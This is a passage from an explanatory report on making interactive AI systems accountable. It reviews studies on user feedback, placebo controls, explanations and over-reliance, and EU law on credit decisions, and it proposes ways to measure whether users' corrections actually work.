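The researchers attribute the contrast between faces and passages to the first task being objective and the second subjective. A face's location is a fact, whereas which five words best identify a passage is partly a matter of opinion. If this explanation is right, designers can avoid distrust by asking for feedback that lets users shape the system instead of only correcting its mistakes.

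The results don't fit this account well. Each passage came from either a history book or a computer science book, so people who corrected a wrong label were also correcting an objective error. On this account, they should have trusted the classifier less than people who gave no feedback, but there was no reliable difference. If the reason is that changing a label takes less effort than redrawing a box and is easier to forget, then the cause is effort, not subjectivity. The account also cannot explain why perceived accuracy rose among people who gave no feedback, since they were not shaping anything.

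The tasks also differed in that one used pictures and the other used text, and only the text classifier explained its outputs. The researchers concede that they did not control for subjectivity and that the explanations may have contributed to the difference. They also suggest that participants gradually adapted their thinking to the classifier. If so, the highlighted words made an unchanged system seem to improve, which would be a reason for caution about explanations. In the sports-email experiments, however, explanations lowered trust in the weaker model.

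An experiment could separate these causes by using the same passages for everyone and showing the highlighted words to only half the participants. Within each half, some would correct labels and others would pick the most relevant words. If objective feedback causes distrust, people who correct labels should trust the classifier less than those who pick words, whether or not they see its explanations.

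### Slight control over an imperfect algorithm

Other experiments have found that people are more willing to rely on a system if they can change its outputs. People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even when it does better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people some control over its outputs would reduce this reluctance.

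The participants predicted real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student, and earned more for better predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how far participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Permitted changes | Chose the model |
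|---|---|
| Laboratory study: none | 32% |
| Laboratory study: up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 76% |
| Laboratory study: any change, but to only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Online study: none | 47% |
| Online study: up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online study: up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online study: up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

The amount of control people had over the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. About as many people chose the model when they could change its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could change them by up to ten. The model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, and a two-percentile change could reduce an error of that size only to 15.5 at best. People with the two-percentile limit changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

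Having more people choose the model helped here because it predicted better than they did. In a third study, the researchers first assigned each of 818 people a method. People who could adjust the model's forecasts freely were more satisfied than people who had to use them unchanged, but their predictions were less accurate (p = .021). People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely.

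Participants then chose a method for a second round. Those who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who could adjust the model's forecasts freely, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. Because participants chose their own methods, these differences may partly reflect differences between the people. But the results fit the researchers' advice to let users make only small changes.

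People who could adjust the model in the first round also rated it more highly relative to themselves. This seems to contradict the 2020 experiment with faces, in which making corrections lowered people's opinion of the system. One possible reason is that the forecasters could not see which forecasts were wrong, so adjusting them did not mean dwelling on an obvious mistake. Another is that their changes took effect at once, whereas the people who corrected boxes could only hope for better results in the next round. Neither study tested these explanations.

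The studies do not show that control helps people choose good algorithms over bad ones. Dietvorst and colleagues used a model that people should have relied on more than they did, and they acknowledge that people may reject a much worse one. If a little control also made people accept a model that was worse than their own judgment, the same design would increase over-reliance.

### Controls that do nothing

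Renner cites the finding that controls may raise satisfaction whether or not they work. It comes from *The illusion of control* (2018), in which Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed. One was a slider that supposedly selected posts by popularity but could show a random selection instead. This placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with no setting.

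A larger study, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, 2025), found a much smaller effect. In it, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with either a working slider, a placebo slider that showed random portions of the feed, or no setting. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between people with the working slider and people who saw a randomly ordered feed with no setting.

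Only 28% of the people with the placebo slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12% and had a similarly small effect on satisfaction. People who had a slider but did not use it were no more satisfied than people without one. A button that only swapped the top two items did not help either. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the effect probably comes from people expecting the slider to improve the feed. But they did not measure these expectations, and people chose whether to use the slider.

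They also suggest why the earlier effect was so much larger. Vaccaro and colleagues had shown only ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider brought up new ones. In the later study, people could keep scrolling. The original placebo may therefore have been useful for seeing more posts, though its label did not say so.

Both lines of research show that satisfaction is poor evidence of accountability. The forecasters were as satisfied with limited control as with complete freedom, so an evaluator could not infer from their ratings how much control they had. In the Twitter study, satisfaction was about the same whether people had a working slider, a fake one or none. Low ratings are also poor evidence that feedback is failing, since the people who corrected faces trusted the system less even when it improved.

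Complaints can also mislead an evaluator. Vaccaro and colleagues found that users often blamed themselves when a setting did not do what they expected. Users who do this have no reason to report the fault, and without reports nobody will ask the company about it.

The law may also require a feedback button to work, even if users are already satisfied with it. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), Piotr Sapiezynski, who helped test TikTok's button with automated accounts, argues that a button that doesn't do what it promises is a deceptive design that violates the EU's Digital Services Act. An investigator would have to test what the button does to find such a violation.

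### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Explanations might reduce over-reliance by letting users see when the system has a bad reason for its output. The best recent summary of the evidence is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis that statistically combines results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set options. People did better with AI advice and explanations than without any help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than with AI advice alone (7,706 participants).

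The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed influential features, showed similar examples or described what would change the output. Gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

Explanations can also improve users' decisions without leading them to reject more wrong advice. Suppose a system gives advice on 100 decisions with two options each and is right on 80. Without explanations, a user accepts 70% of both the right and the wrong advice. With explanations, she accepts 80% of both. She then makes 68 correct decisions instead of 62, but rejects only 4 pieces of wrong advice instead of 6.

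| Out of 100 decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 4 |
| Correct decisions in total | 62 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 | 16 |

The user makes six more correct decisions, but her over-reliance on the system has also increased. An evaluator who measured only performance would conclude that the explanations had helped her judge the advice, when they had only made her more likely to follow it.

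Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (November 2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. Half of each group also received plain-language explanations.

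Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.16, with a confidence interval from 1.00, which would mean no effect, to 1.33. If people would have been right 70% of the time without explanations, they would be right about 73% of the time with them. Explanations also made people follow the advice more, and this effect did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

The separate conclusions did not help people find errors either. People's decisions did not change when the photographs and the specifications pointed to different prices, although the researchers had expected this disagreement to make them look more critically. Agreement between the two made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

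The experiment was designed so that the system was right 75% of the time whether its separate conclusions agreed or conflicted, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Participants had no obvious way to know this, and in many real systems two sources that agree probably deserve more trust. But where disagreement is a sign of error, ignoring it would do more harm than it did here. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. They have not yet tested these changes.

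#### Conditions that matter

Several conditions seem to matter more than whether the system gives an explanation at all. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's reliance depended largely on whether they could verify a claim themselves. The students who checked worked maths solutions could do this because each step was on the screen. A clearer layout helped them find the faulty step. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular, so an explanation with visible flaws can be more useful than a smooth one.

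Long, fluent text tends to push users' trust out of line with the system's accuracy. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people believed plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate or logical. It proposes giving supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, to counteract under-reliance without encouraging people who already trust the system too much. This would require a reasonably good estimate of each user's trust, and a system that used the estimate only to persuade doubtful users could lead them to accept its errors.

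Cau and Spano compared explanations of single outputs with explanations of the whole model in two studies, one on loan approval and one on job candidates. The system's confidence in its answers was the strongest predictor in their analysis of decision accuracy and over-reliance. Designers therefore need to check how often the system's confident answers are correct, as well as how good its explanations are.

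Another approach is to make people think before they accept the system's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. This might also reduce the anchoring that affects people who label data. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that such measures reduce over-reliance but take more effort. A bank could limit that effort by requiring these measures only for a sample of files or for decisions that are hard to reverse.

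An explanation is most useful to the loan clerk when she can check it against something outside the system. If it gives the applicant's income as $24,000, she can look at the payslip and see that the figure should be $42,000. She has no such way to check an explanation that calls the applicant's "overall financial profile" risky, though it may sound just as convincing.

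## Deciding who must answer for errors users report

The clerk who checks the payslip finds that the bank's model refused an applicant because it had her income as $24,000 instead of $42,000. Suppose the clerk reports this with a "Report an error" button that the bank has given its staff. Her report is useful, but nobody has to read it, reply to her, or justify or reconsider the refusal. The bank is no more accountable in Bovens's sense, because it still does not have to answer to anyone. The applicant is worse off than the clerk, because only staff have the button.

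### What a feedback button lacks

Five additions would require the bank to deal with the report: a record, a named person or body with the power to act, a reply that gives reasons, a remedy, and a way to appeal outside the bank. The table shows what happens to the refused application with and without each one.

| Addition | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the report | The model has changed since the refusal, and nobody can reproduce the decision | The bank has kept the application, the income figure, the version of the model and its explanation |
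| Named person or body with power to act | The report reaches a developer who has no say over loans | A credit manager can reverse the refusal and order a repair |
| Reasoned reply | The applicant hears nothing, or gets an automatic thank-you | By a fixed date, she learns what went wrong and what the bank will do |
| Remedy | The bank corrects the figure, but the refusal stands | The bank assesses her again with the right income and makes good any loss |
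| Outside route of appeal | The bank has the last word | An authority or a court can examine the decision |

The record matters more for an interactive system than for an ordinary one, because the model that made the decision may no longer exist by the time someone complains. It should also cover what people did. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) recommend reviewability, a framework proposed by Cobbe and others that requires records of the whole process, from the decision to commission a system to any later investigation. At the bank, such records would show who decided to take incomes from scanned payslips and whether anyone had tested the scanner.

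A remedy for the applicant also does not repair the system. If the scanner misread her payslip, it has probably misread other applicants' payslips, and those applicants may never find out. The credit manager therefore needs the power to reopen her case and to have the bank search for similar ones.

The bank does not have to agree with every report. If the payslip turns out to be forged, the manager can uphold the refusal and explain why. A personal junk-mail filter does not need this process, because its user can correct it herself.

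### Whether explanations shift the blame

Explanations and feedback can also make it easier for a company to avoid answering for errors. Lima and colleagues argue that explanations given after a decision may draw blame away from the people who built the system. People judge others partly by their reasons, so a program that seems to give reasons may seem to deserve blame itself. Blame may also fall on the person the decision is about, because an explanation of what would have changed the result suggests that she could have changed it. A company can encourage both impressions, and it decides what the explanations contain.

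The evidence that explanations shift blame to the program is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm, in one study about as much as they blamed human judges. But they acknowledge that people blame AI systems whether or not the system provides explanations. To test the claim, researchers would have to present the same harmful decision with and without an explanation and compare whom people blame.

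The concern about the applicant is easier to see in practice. Suppose the bank approves loans like hers from an income of $30,000. It could explain the refusal in two ways:

- "We would have approved your application if your income had been $6,000 higher."
- "We recorded your income as $24,000. We would have approved your application at $30,000."

Both explanations describe the model correctly. The first leads the applicant to conclude that she earns too little, so she may look for extra work. The second lets her see at once that the bank has the wrong income figure. An explanation of what would have changed the result should therefore include the data the system used.

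Feedback creates a similar risk, although Lima and colleagues discuss only explanations. After a bad decision, the bank could point out that the clerk had seen the explanation and did not press the button for reporting errors. Lima and colleagues note that a system's users may absorb responsibility from its designers because the users are closer to the harmful decision. Users may also accept the blame, as many did in the study by Vaccaro and colleagues. Whether blaming the clerk is fair depends on how much time she had for each file and whether she had the authority to overrule the model.

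The main reply to the objection is that people cannot contest a decision if they do not know its grounds. Without an explanation, the applicant would never have learned about the $24,000. Lima and colleagues accept that explainable systems are necessary for responsible use, but they doubt that explanations are enough. They want binding regulation so that designers cannot escape responsibility, and they prefer models that people can follow directly to models that need a separate explanation afterwards.

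Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, suggests a way to reduce the conflict. She argues that researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people contest decisions, and that explanations should cover both how the system reached a result and why an organisation developed and deployed it. This would draw attention to the people who made those choices, which should make it harder to blame the program. Her paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea.

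Explanations can still leave too much work to the person who was wronged. Lima and colleagues cite American labour law, under which victims of one form of discrimination have to prove it. An explanation that seems to help them may only reinforce the expectation that they provide the proof, although they neither control nor fully understand the system. A bank could avoid this by asking the applicant only which figure she disputes, then checking it against its own records.

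### What makes a decision seem fair

In another 2023 study, which used loan applications, Yurrita and colleagues separately tested the effects of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision. Explanations made people feel more fairly informed. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did.

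This is a reasonable response from an applicant's point of view. She cannot tell whether the person overseeing the model reads her file or approves every output, but with a right to contest, she can start a review herself. Oversight may still have a small effect that the study missed.

Perceived fairness is no better evidence of accountability than satisfaction. Even an appeal form that nobody reads might make a procedure seem fairer, so a bank that wanted to show that its appeals process works would have to report what happened to the appeals.

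### What EU law requires

European Union law gives people some of the five additions, though mostly the right to information. The leading case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a law blog article, the customer's credit score was in fact good, and she took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority.

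An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or even adequate reasons for withholding it. When she tried to enforce this decision, a second court asked the EU's highest court what the company actually had to tell her. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, summarises the answer in case C-203/22:

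- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.
- Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result.
- If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

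The first point is close to what Kulesza and colleagues call soundness. Plausible reasons from a bank's language model would presumably not satisfy it if they had nothing to do with how the model scored the applicant. The first point should also lead the bank to disclose the $24,000, which an explanation limited to the second point might leave out. The third point lets an outside body examine a system even when the applicant cannot see all of it.

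The ruling is about information. The Court did not decide whether the customer should have had her phone contract, and it left the dispute itself to the Austrian courts. Under other parts of the GDPR, people can have inaccurate personal data corrected, and after certain fully automated decisions they can request human intervention and contest the result. The case also shows how responsibility can be split. The phone operator refused the contract, but the customer had to pursue Dun & Bradstreet to find out why.

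#### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, such as a bank, which uses it. The table gives the dates for credit assessment and is based on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act.

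| Article | What it requires | What a refused applicant gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 26 (human oversight) | The provider makes it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system, and the deployer chooses overseers with the competence, training and authority to do so | Correction, if an overseer steps in | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 (notice) | The deployer tells people that it uses such a system in decisions about them | Information | 2 December 2027 |
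| 20 (corrective action) | The provider repairs, disables or withdraws a system that breaks the Act's rules | A repaired system, but no new decision | 2 December 2027 |
| 85 (complaints) | The supervisory authority takes complaints into account in its work | An outside body to complain to, but no promised remedy | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 (explanation) | The deployer explains the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Information | 2 August 2026, but see below |

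The later dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as credit assessment, and set August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It did not postpone the separate chapter that contains Articles 85 and 86. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendment did not specifically address keep their dates.

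Even so, it is unclear whether an applicant could use Article 86 in December 2026. The right covers decisions based on a high-risk system, but the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed rules. Another provision exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption would cover every credit model now in use. In the applicant's favor, Article 86 refers to the systems listed in the annex, and that list already exists. No court appears to have settled the question.

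The applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR for now. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would mainly fill gaps. One likely gap is a decision a clerk makes herself after looking at the model's score, since the GDPR right in the Austrian case concerned automated decisions.

The articles on human oversight give power to the overseer, not the applicant. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an output and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But it does not let an applicant demand that an overseer look at her case. An overseer who can reverse a refusal may also be unable to change the model that will produce the next one.

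Article 27, which also applies from December 2027, comes closest to requiring the kind of process the bank lacks. Before a deployer first uses a credit-assessment system, it must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights and describe what it will do if those risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The article does not set a deadline for replies or require a particular remedy, so a bank could meet the requirement to describe its complaints process even if that process were slow and unhelpful.

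Complaining to an outside body under Article 85 also requires an authority to receive the complaint. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) noted that most member states were not on track to set up their supervisory authorities by the August deadline. Such an authority would also have to examine whether overseers' interventions change anything, not only whether overseers have a button to press, a question the audits of Facebook and Instagram left open.

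### When users' corrections conflict

The bank can correct one applicant's income without affecting anyone else, but correcting how a shared model weighs evidence affects later applicants too. If a loan officer gets the model to count seasonal income for less, every seasonal worker who applies afterwards will get a different assessment, including those whose files go to other officers.

The email program shows how such corrections can collide. Suppose a sports club uses one copy of it for all its staff. The word "goal" starts out five times as probable in hockey mail as in baseball mail. The coach's assistant, who sees it used for aims, names it as a baseball word, and the 20% rule reduces the ratio to about 3.3. The coach's email moves to the baseball folder. Then the hockey secretary, who sees the word in match reports, names it as a hockey word:

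5 × (0.8 / 1.2) × (1.2 / 0.8) = 5

The ratio is back where it started, and the coach's email returns to the hockey folder. Both people were right about their own mail, and the program followed both corrections exactly, but to the assistant it will look as if hers had no effect.

Adding up corrections does not settle such conflicts fairly. If the program received ten corrections in favour of baseball and one in favour of hockey, the word "goal" would count as evidence for baseball by nearly 8 to 1, and the program would start to misclassify match reports. All ten corrections might come from one person. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the withdrawn GPT-4o update carried a similar risk.

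The club could give each staff member a personal copy of the program, so that "goal" can mean different things in the assistant's inbox and the secretary's. This works for email because each person's corrections affect only their own messages. If a bank did the same, two applicants with identical finances could get different answers depending on which officer handled their files.

A bank therefore needs to separate corrections of fact from corrections of policy. A clerk who has seen the payslip should be able to correct an income figure immediately. A proposal to give seasonal income less weight should go to someone responsible for lending policy, who can test it on past applications, see whose results would change and decide whether the change is justified. This is slower than letting the model learn from every click, but it means there is a person who can be asked why the model treats seasonal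 workers as it does.

That person also has to consider people who never give feedback. Loan officers can correct the model, but applicants usually can't, and the two groups have different interests. An officer whose manager criticises her for unpaid loans has reason to make the model stricter, and she will seldom hear from the creditworthy applicants it refuses as a result.

Article 15 of the AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future input. This could happen at the bank if officers simply confirmed the model's refusals because of the anchoring that Ghai and colleagues suspected, and the model then trained on those refusals. The article also applies to credit models from December 2027, but it does not specify whose correction should count when users disagree.

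Providers have another reason to decide this in advance. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. A provider that lets customers' corrections retrain a credit model should therefore specify which kinds of correction it will accept and how much they may change the model.

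The bank should also give reasons to officers whose proposals it rejects, and it should keep the proposals. If only one officer objects to how the model treats seasonal workers, that may be because no other officer handles many of their applications.

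## Testing whether a system has become more accountable

A bank could keep records, respond to error reports and allow outside appeals, and still not know whether its loan officers notice the model's errors or whether their corrections work. To find out, an evaluator has to follow individual errors from the wrong output to the remedy, and seven outcomes are worth counting.

| Outcome | What to count | Out of |
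|---|---|---|
| Errors found | Wrong outputs that users mark as wrong | All wrong outputs they saw |
| Causes identified | Errors whose real cause users can name | All wrong outputs they saw |
| Corrections that work on the case | Wrong outputs that become right after the update | All wrong outputs they saw |
| Corrections that carry over | Similar errors, which users did not see, that become right | All similar errors tested |
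| Correct outputs broken | Right outputs that become wrong | A random sample of right outputs |
| Reports answered | Reports that get a reasoned reply by a set date | All reports |
| Remedies given | People who get a new decision or compensation | Everyone the errors harmed, whether or not anyone reported it |

An experiment can measure the first five. Reports answered and remedies given depend on the institution, so the evaluator needs its records.

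### How to count them

An evaluator can use cases with known answers in an experiment, but nobody knows how many errors a working system makes, and user reports leave out every error that users missed. *One note in three* (2026) estimates the total without relying on user reports for three AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's consultation. Twelve searches of 565 notes produced a list of possible errors, and a panel rejected about nine in ten of them, leaving 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3%). The true share is probably higher, because both the searches and the panel could miss real errors. If doctors had reported 20 of those 177 notes, the evaluator would know that they had reported about 11% of the notes found to be faulty.

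*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests whether users understand an AI system by having them predict its outputs. Participants predict how the system will classify 20 examples, seeing the answer after each, and then predict 20 more without seeing the answers. An evaluator should also ask users to explain the reasons behind an output, because the two tests can give different results. In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025), 69 people watched an AI program play a game similar to noughts and crosses. Those who had an improved display of the program's reasoning described that reasoning better but were no better at predicting its next move.

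It is easy to check whether a correction worked when the output is a label, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer has been corrected. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), annotators read the conversation, the user's correction and the revised answer, and decide whether the revision resolves the correction.

The evaluator also needs to know what would have happened without the correction, since a language model may change its answer anyway. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits medical AI systems, has a good design for this. It takes the first serious error in a case, keeps everything up to that point the same and reruns the next two steps in four ways: with no correction, with a bare message that the decision was not accepted, with a structured correction that gives reasons, and with the same correction in ordinary prose.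 If the bare message works as well as the full correction, the system did not need the user's knowledge of the case.

*Not One Belief* (2026) counts both the wrong answers that an intervention corrects and the right answers that it spoils. A small language model had answered 81 trivia questions wrongly and stuck to its answers. Asking up to eight more times corrected three of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Giving the model the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. On 114 questions that the model had been answering correctly, one of these wordings made four answers wrong.

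To test whether correcting a model on one case helps it on others, an evaluator needs both similar cases and look-alikes, which resemble the original but need a different answer. If the coach's assistant has corrected how the email program treats "goal", a similar case is another baseball email in which the word means an aim, and a look-alike is a hockey match report. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which tests how AI agents reuse stored corrections, includes such look-alikes. Its own method succeeded on 49.8% of them and an older method on 36.4%. Using stored corrections made things worse in 11.8% of cases with the paper's method and 27.6% with the older one.

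### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives loan officers 500 old files to review. The bank's model made errors on 100 of them, all refusals of creditworthy applicants, and the officers do not know which. They can correct a copy of the model. For each error, the evaluator has set aside a similar file that the model also got wrong.

| Step | Errors remaining | Lost at this step |
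|---|---|---|
| Shown to the officers | 100 | |
| Noticed | 60 | 40 |
| Correction submitted | 45 | 15 |
| Fixed | 36 | 9 |
| Similar file also fixed | 27 | 9 |

The officers also name the real cause of 50 errors. The model fixed only 36, so officers understood at least 14 errors that they could not or did not correct.

The largest loss comes before anyone gives feedback, when officers miss errors. If the model followed every correction perfectly, it would fix 45 errors instead of 36. If the officers noticed 80 errors instead of 60 and the later steps worked no better, it would fix 48. The bank should therefore first find out why officers miss errors. The 15 errors that they noticed but did not correct need a different remedy, perhaps a shorter form or more time per file.

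The corrections also turn five of the 400 right decisions (1.25%) into wrong ones. Whether that matters depends on how accurate the model was before the corrections. Suppose the same rates hold for 10,000 new files.

| Model's accuracy before | Errors fixed (27%) | Right decisions broken (1.25%) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 540 | 100 | 440 |
| 95% | 135 | 119 | 16 |

The corrections barely improve the more accurate model overall, although the officers would see the same success rate on the files they corrected.

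A satisfaction survey would miss most of this. Of the officers' 45 corrections, 36 worked, so the officers would have good reason to agree that the model does what they ask. They could not complain about the 40 errors they did not notice, or about the similar files and broken decisions they never saw.

Suppose the bank had received the 45 corrections as reports when the files were new, sent a reasoned reply to 30 of them and reassessed 18 applicants. Those 18 would be 40% of the reported cases, but only 18% of the 100 people the model had wrongly refused. The bank would not have reassessed the other 82, including some whose cases had helped to improve the model.

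In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), twenty people taught a system physical activities by demonstrating and describing them, then corrected what it had learned. Eighteen found correcting it easy. The completeness of the resulting programs rose by 16.7% on average, but the standard deviation was 18.5, so some people's corrections probably achieved little.

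### Choosing which actions to test

Before a study, the evaluator has to decide what users should be able to do with an explanation. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) list 60 such actions in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for about 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers one that places students in courses. Both groups looked at a mock-up of the screen and described what they would do with it.

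The researchers sorted the answers into 30 mental actions (such as judging the model's performance), 13 actions within the AI system and 17 outside it. They matched the actions to 12 kinds of information that people wanted. The table shows which actions fit the outcomes an evaluator needs to count.

| Outcome | Closest actions in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| Errors found | Validate information from the system, judge model performance |
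| Causes identified | Understand the data that influence the output |
| Corrections that work on the case | Correct information, modify how the algorithm works |
| Corrections that carry over | None |
| Correct outputs broken | None |
| Reports answered | Request system support, know whom to contact |
| Remedies given | Counter harm |

The catalogue is most useful for making a vague goal specific. A designer who says that an explanation "supports oversight" can pick "correct information" from the catalogue and then test whether users do it. The interviews also help designers set a deadline for replies. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes, and a teacher said she would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct an error.

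Mansi and colleagues' list of actions covers little of what users might do after a correction. The 13 actions within the system include accepting its output, but not rejecting it, undoing a change or checking whether a correction worked. One likely reason is that the mock-up did not respond to clicks, so nobody experienced a failed correction. Mansi and colleagues also interviewed no patients or students, and the list has no action for appealing against a decision.

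Participants mentioned mental actions 2,190 times, actions within the system 200 times and actions outside it 270 times. These counts need careful interpretation because they record what people said they would do or wanted to do. One "action" mentioned by a doctor was "I think I would trust the application more", and an evaluator who chose that as an outcome would be measuring attitudes again. The researchers call the findings formative and note that they dealt mainly with written explanations.

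### Designing the experiment

Many earlier experiments could not measure control because the researchers only pretended to update the model. Smith-Renner and colleagues promised an update that never came during the session, and Honeycutt and colleagues fixed their system's accuracy in advance, regardless of what people corrected. One reason to do this is to separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of a better model.

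*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) recommends testing interactive explanations with "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly plays the part of the system, because a complete interactive system is hard to build.

However, such a study cannot show whether users control the system. Researchers can apply the feedback afterwards, as Smith-Renner and colleagues did, but participants never find out that a correction has failed, so they never try a better one. People are supposed to steer an interactive system by trial and error, so the pretence removes much of what an evaluator wants to test.

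A better design has four groups:

| | Model updates after each correction | Model does not use corrections, and participants know it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| No explanations | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Everyone can enter the same kinds of feedback, and each person in groups 1 and 3 has a separate copy of the model. After the session, the evaluator applies the corrections from groups 2 and 4 to further copies, so every group has a score for successful corrections. Comparing groups 1 and 3 shows whether explanations help people control a system that responds to them. Comparing groups 3 and 4 shows how much people gain from seeing the effects of their corrections. If groups 1 and 2 trust the model equally, their trust does not depend on whether it responds to their feedback.

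People who know that the model will ignore their corrections may not try very hard. The evaluator can pay everyone a bonus for each correction that works, including those applied later. How the bonus is calculated can affect how careful people are. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, found that paying people only for chess puzzles they solved without a mistake did not motivate them to be careful after they had made one, so they switched to deducting 20% per mistake.

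#### The delayed test

Corrections may not last, so the evaluator should test the model again after a week or more, once it has gone through its normal updates. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that they had previously failed. When an agent drew a lesson from its mistake and then succeeded, 76.9% of these repairs still worked the second time it encountered the task and 67.3% still worked the third time. For an agent that only tried again, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. Many of its successes were apparently luck, but a single test right after the correction would have counted them as repairs.

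An evaluator who only reads a system's stored notes can overestimate or underestimate how well it has corrected its errors. *KEEPER* (2026) follows the memory of an agent moving through a simulated home. The agent corrected a wrong note about its location but later made the same kind of mistake again. A false note about the contents of a pot eventually disappeared, although the agent had never corrected it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), by contrast, telling a personal assistant to edit its notes reduced failures in later chats from about 35% to 30%, although about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. Taking the claim back in conversation worked less well. The delayed test should therefore give the system new tasks and check what it does.

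The participants should return for the delayed test too, because someone who could name the cause of an error with the explanation on screen may not recognise the same fault a week later.

### How many participants the study needs

Suppose that 40% of corrections succeed without explanations, and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people per group is:

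n = (1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. With rates of .4 and .6, the result is about 97 people per group.

Detecting an interaction takes more participants. Suppose explanations raise the success rate from 40% to 60% when the model updates, but leave it at 40% when it does not. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, or 20 points. Estimating it involves four uncertain percentages instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed per group to about 194, or 776 in all. If explanations also raised the rate to 50% without updates, the interaction would be only 10 points. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number needed, so the study would require about 776 people in each of the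 four groups.

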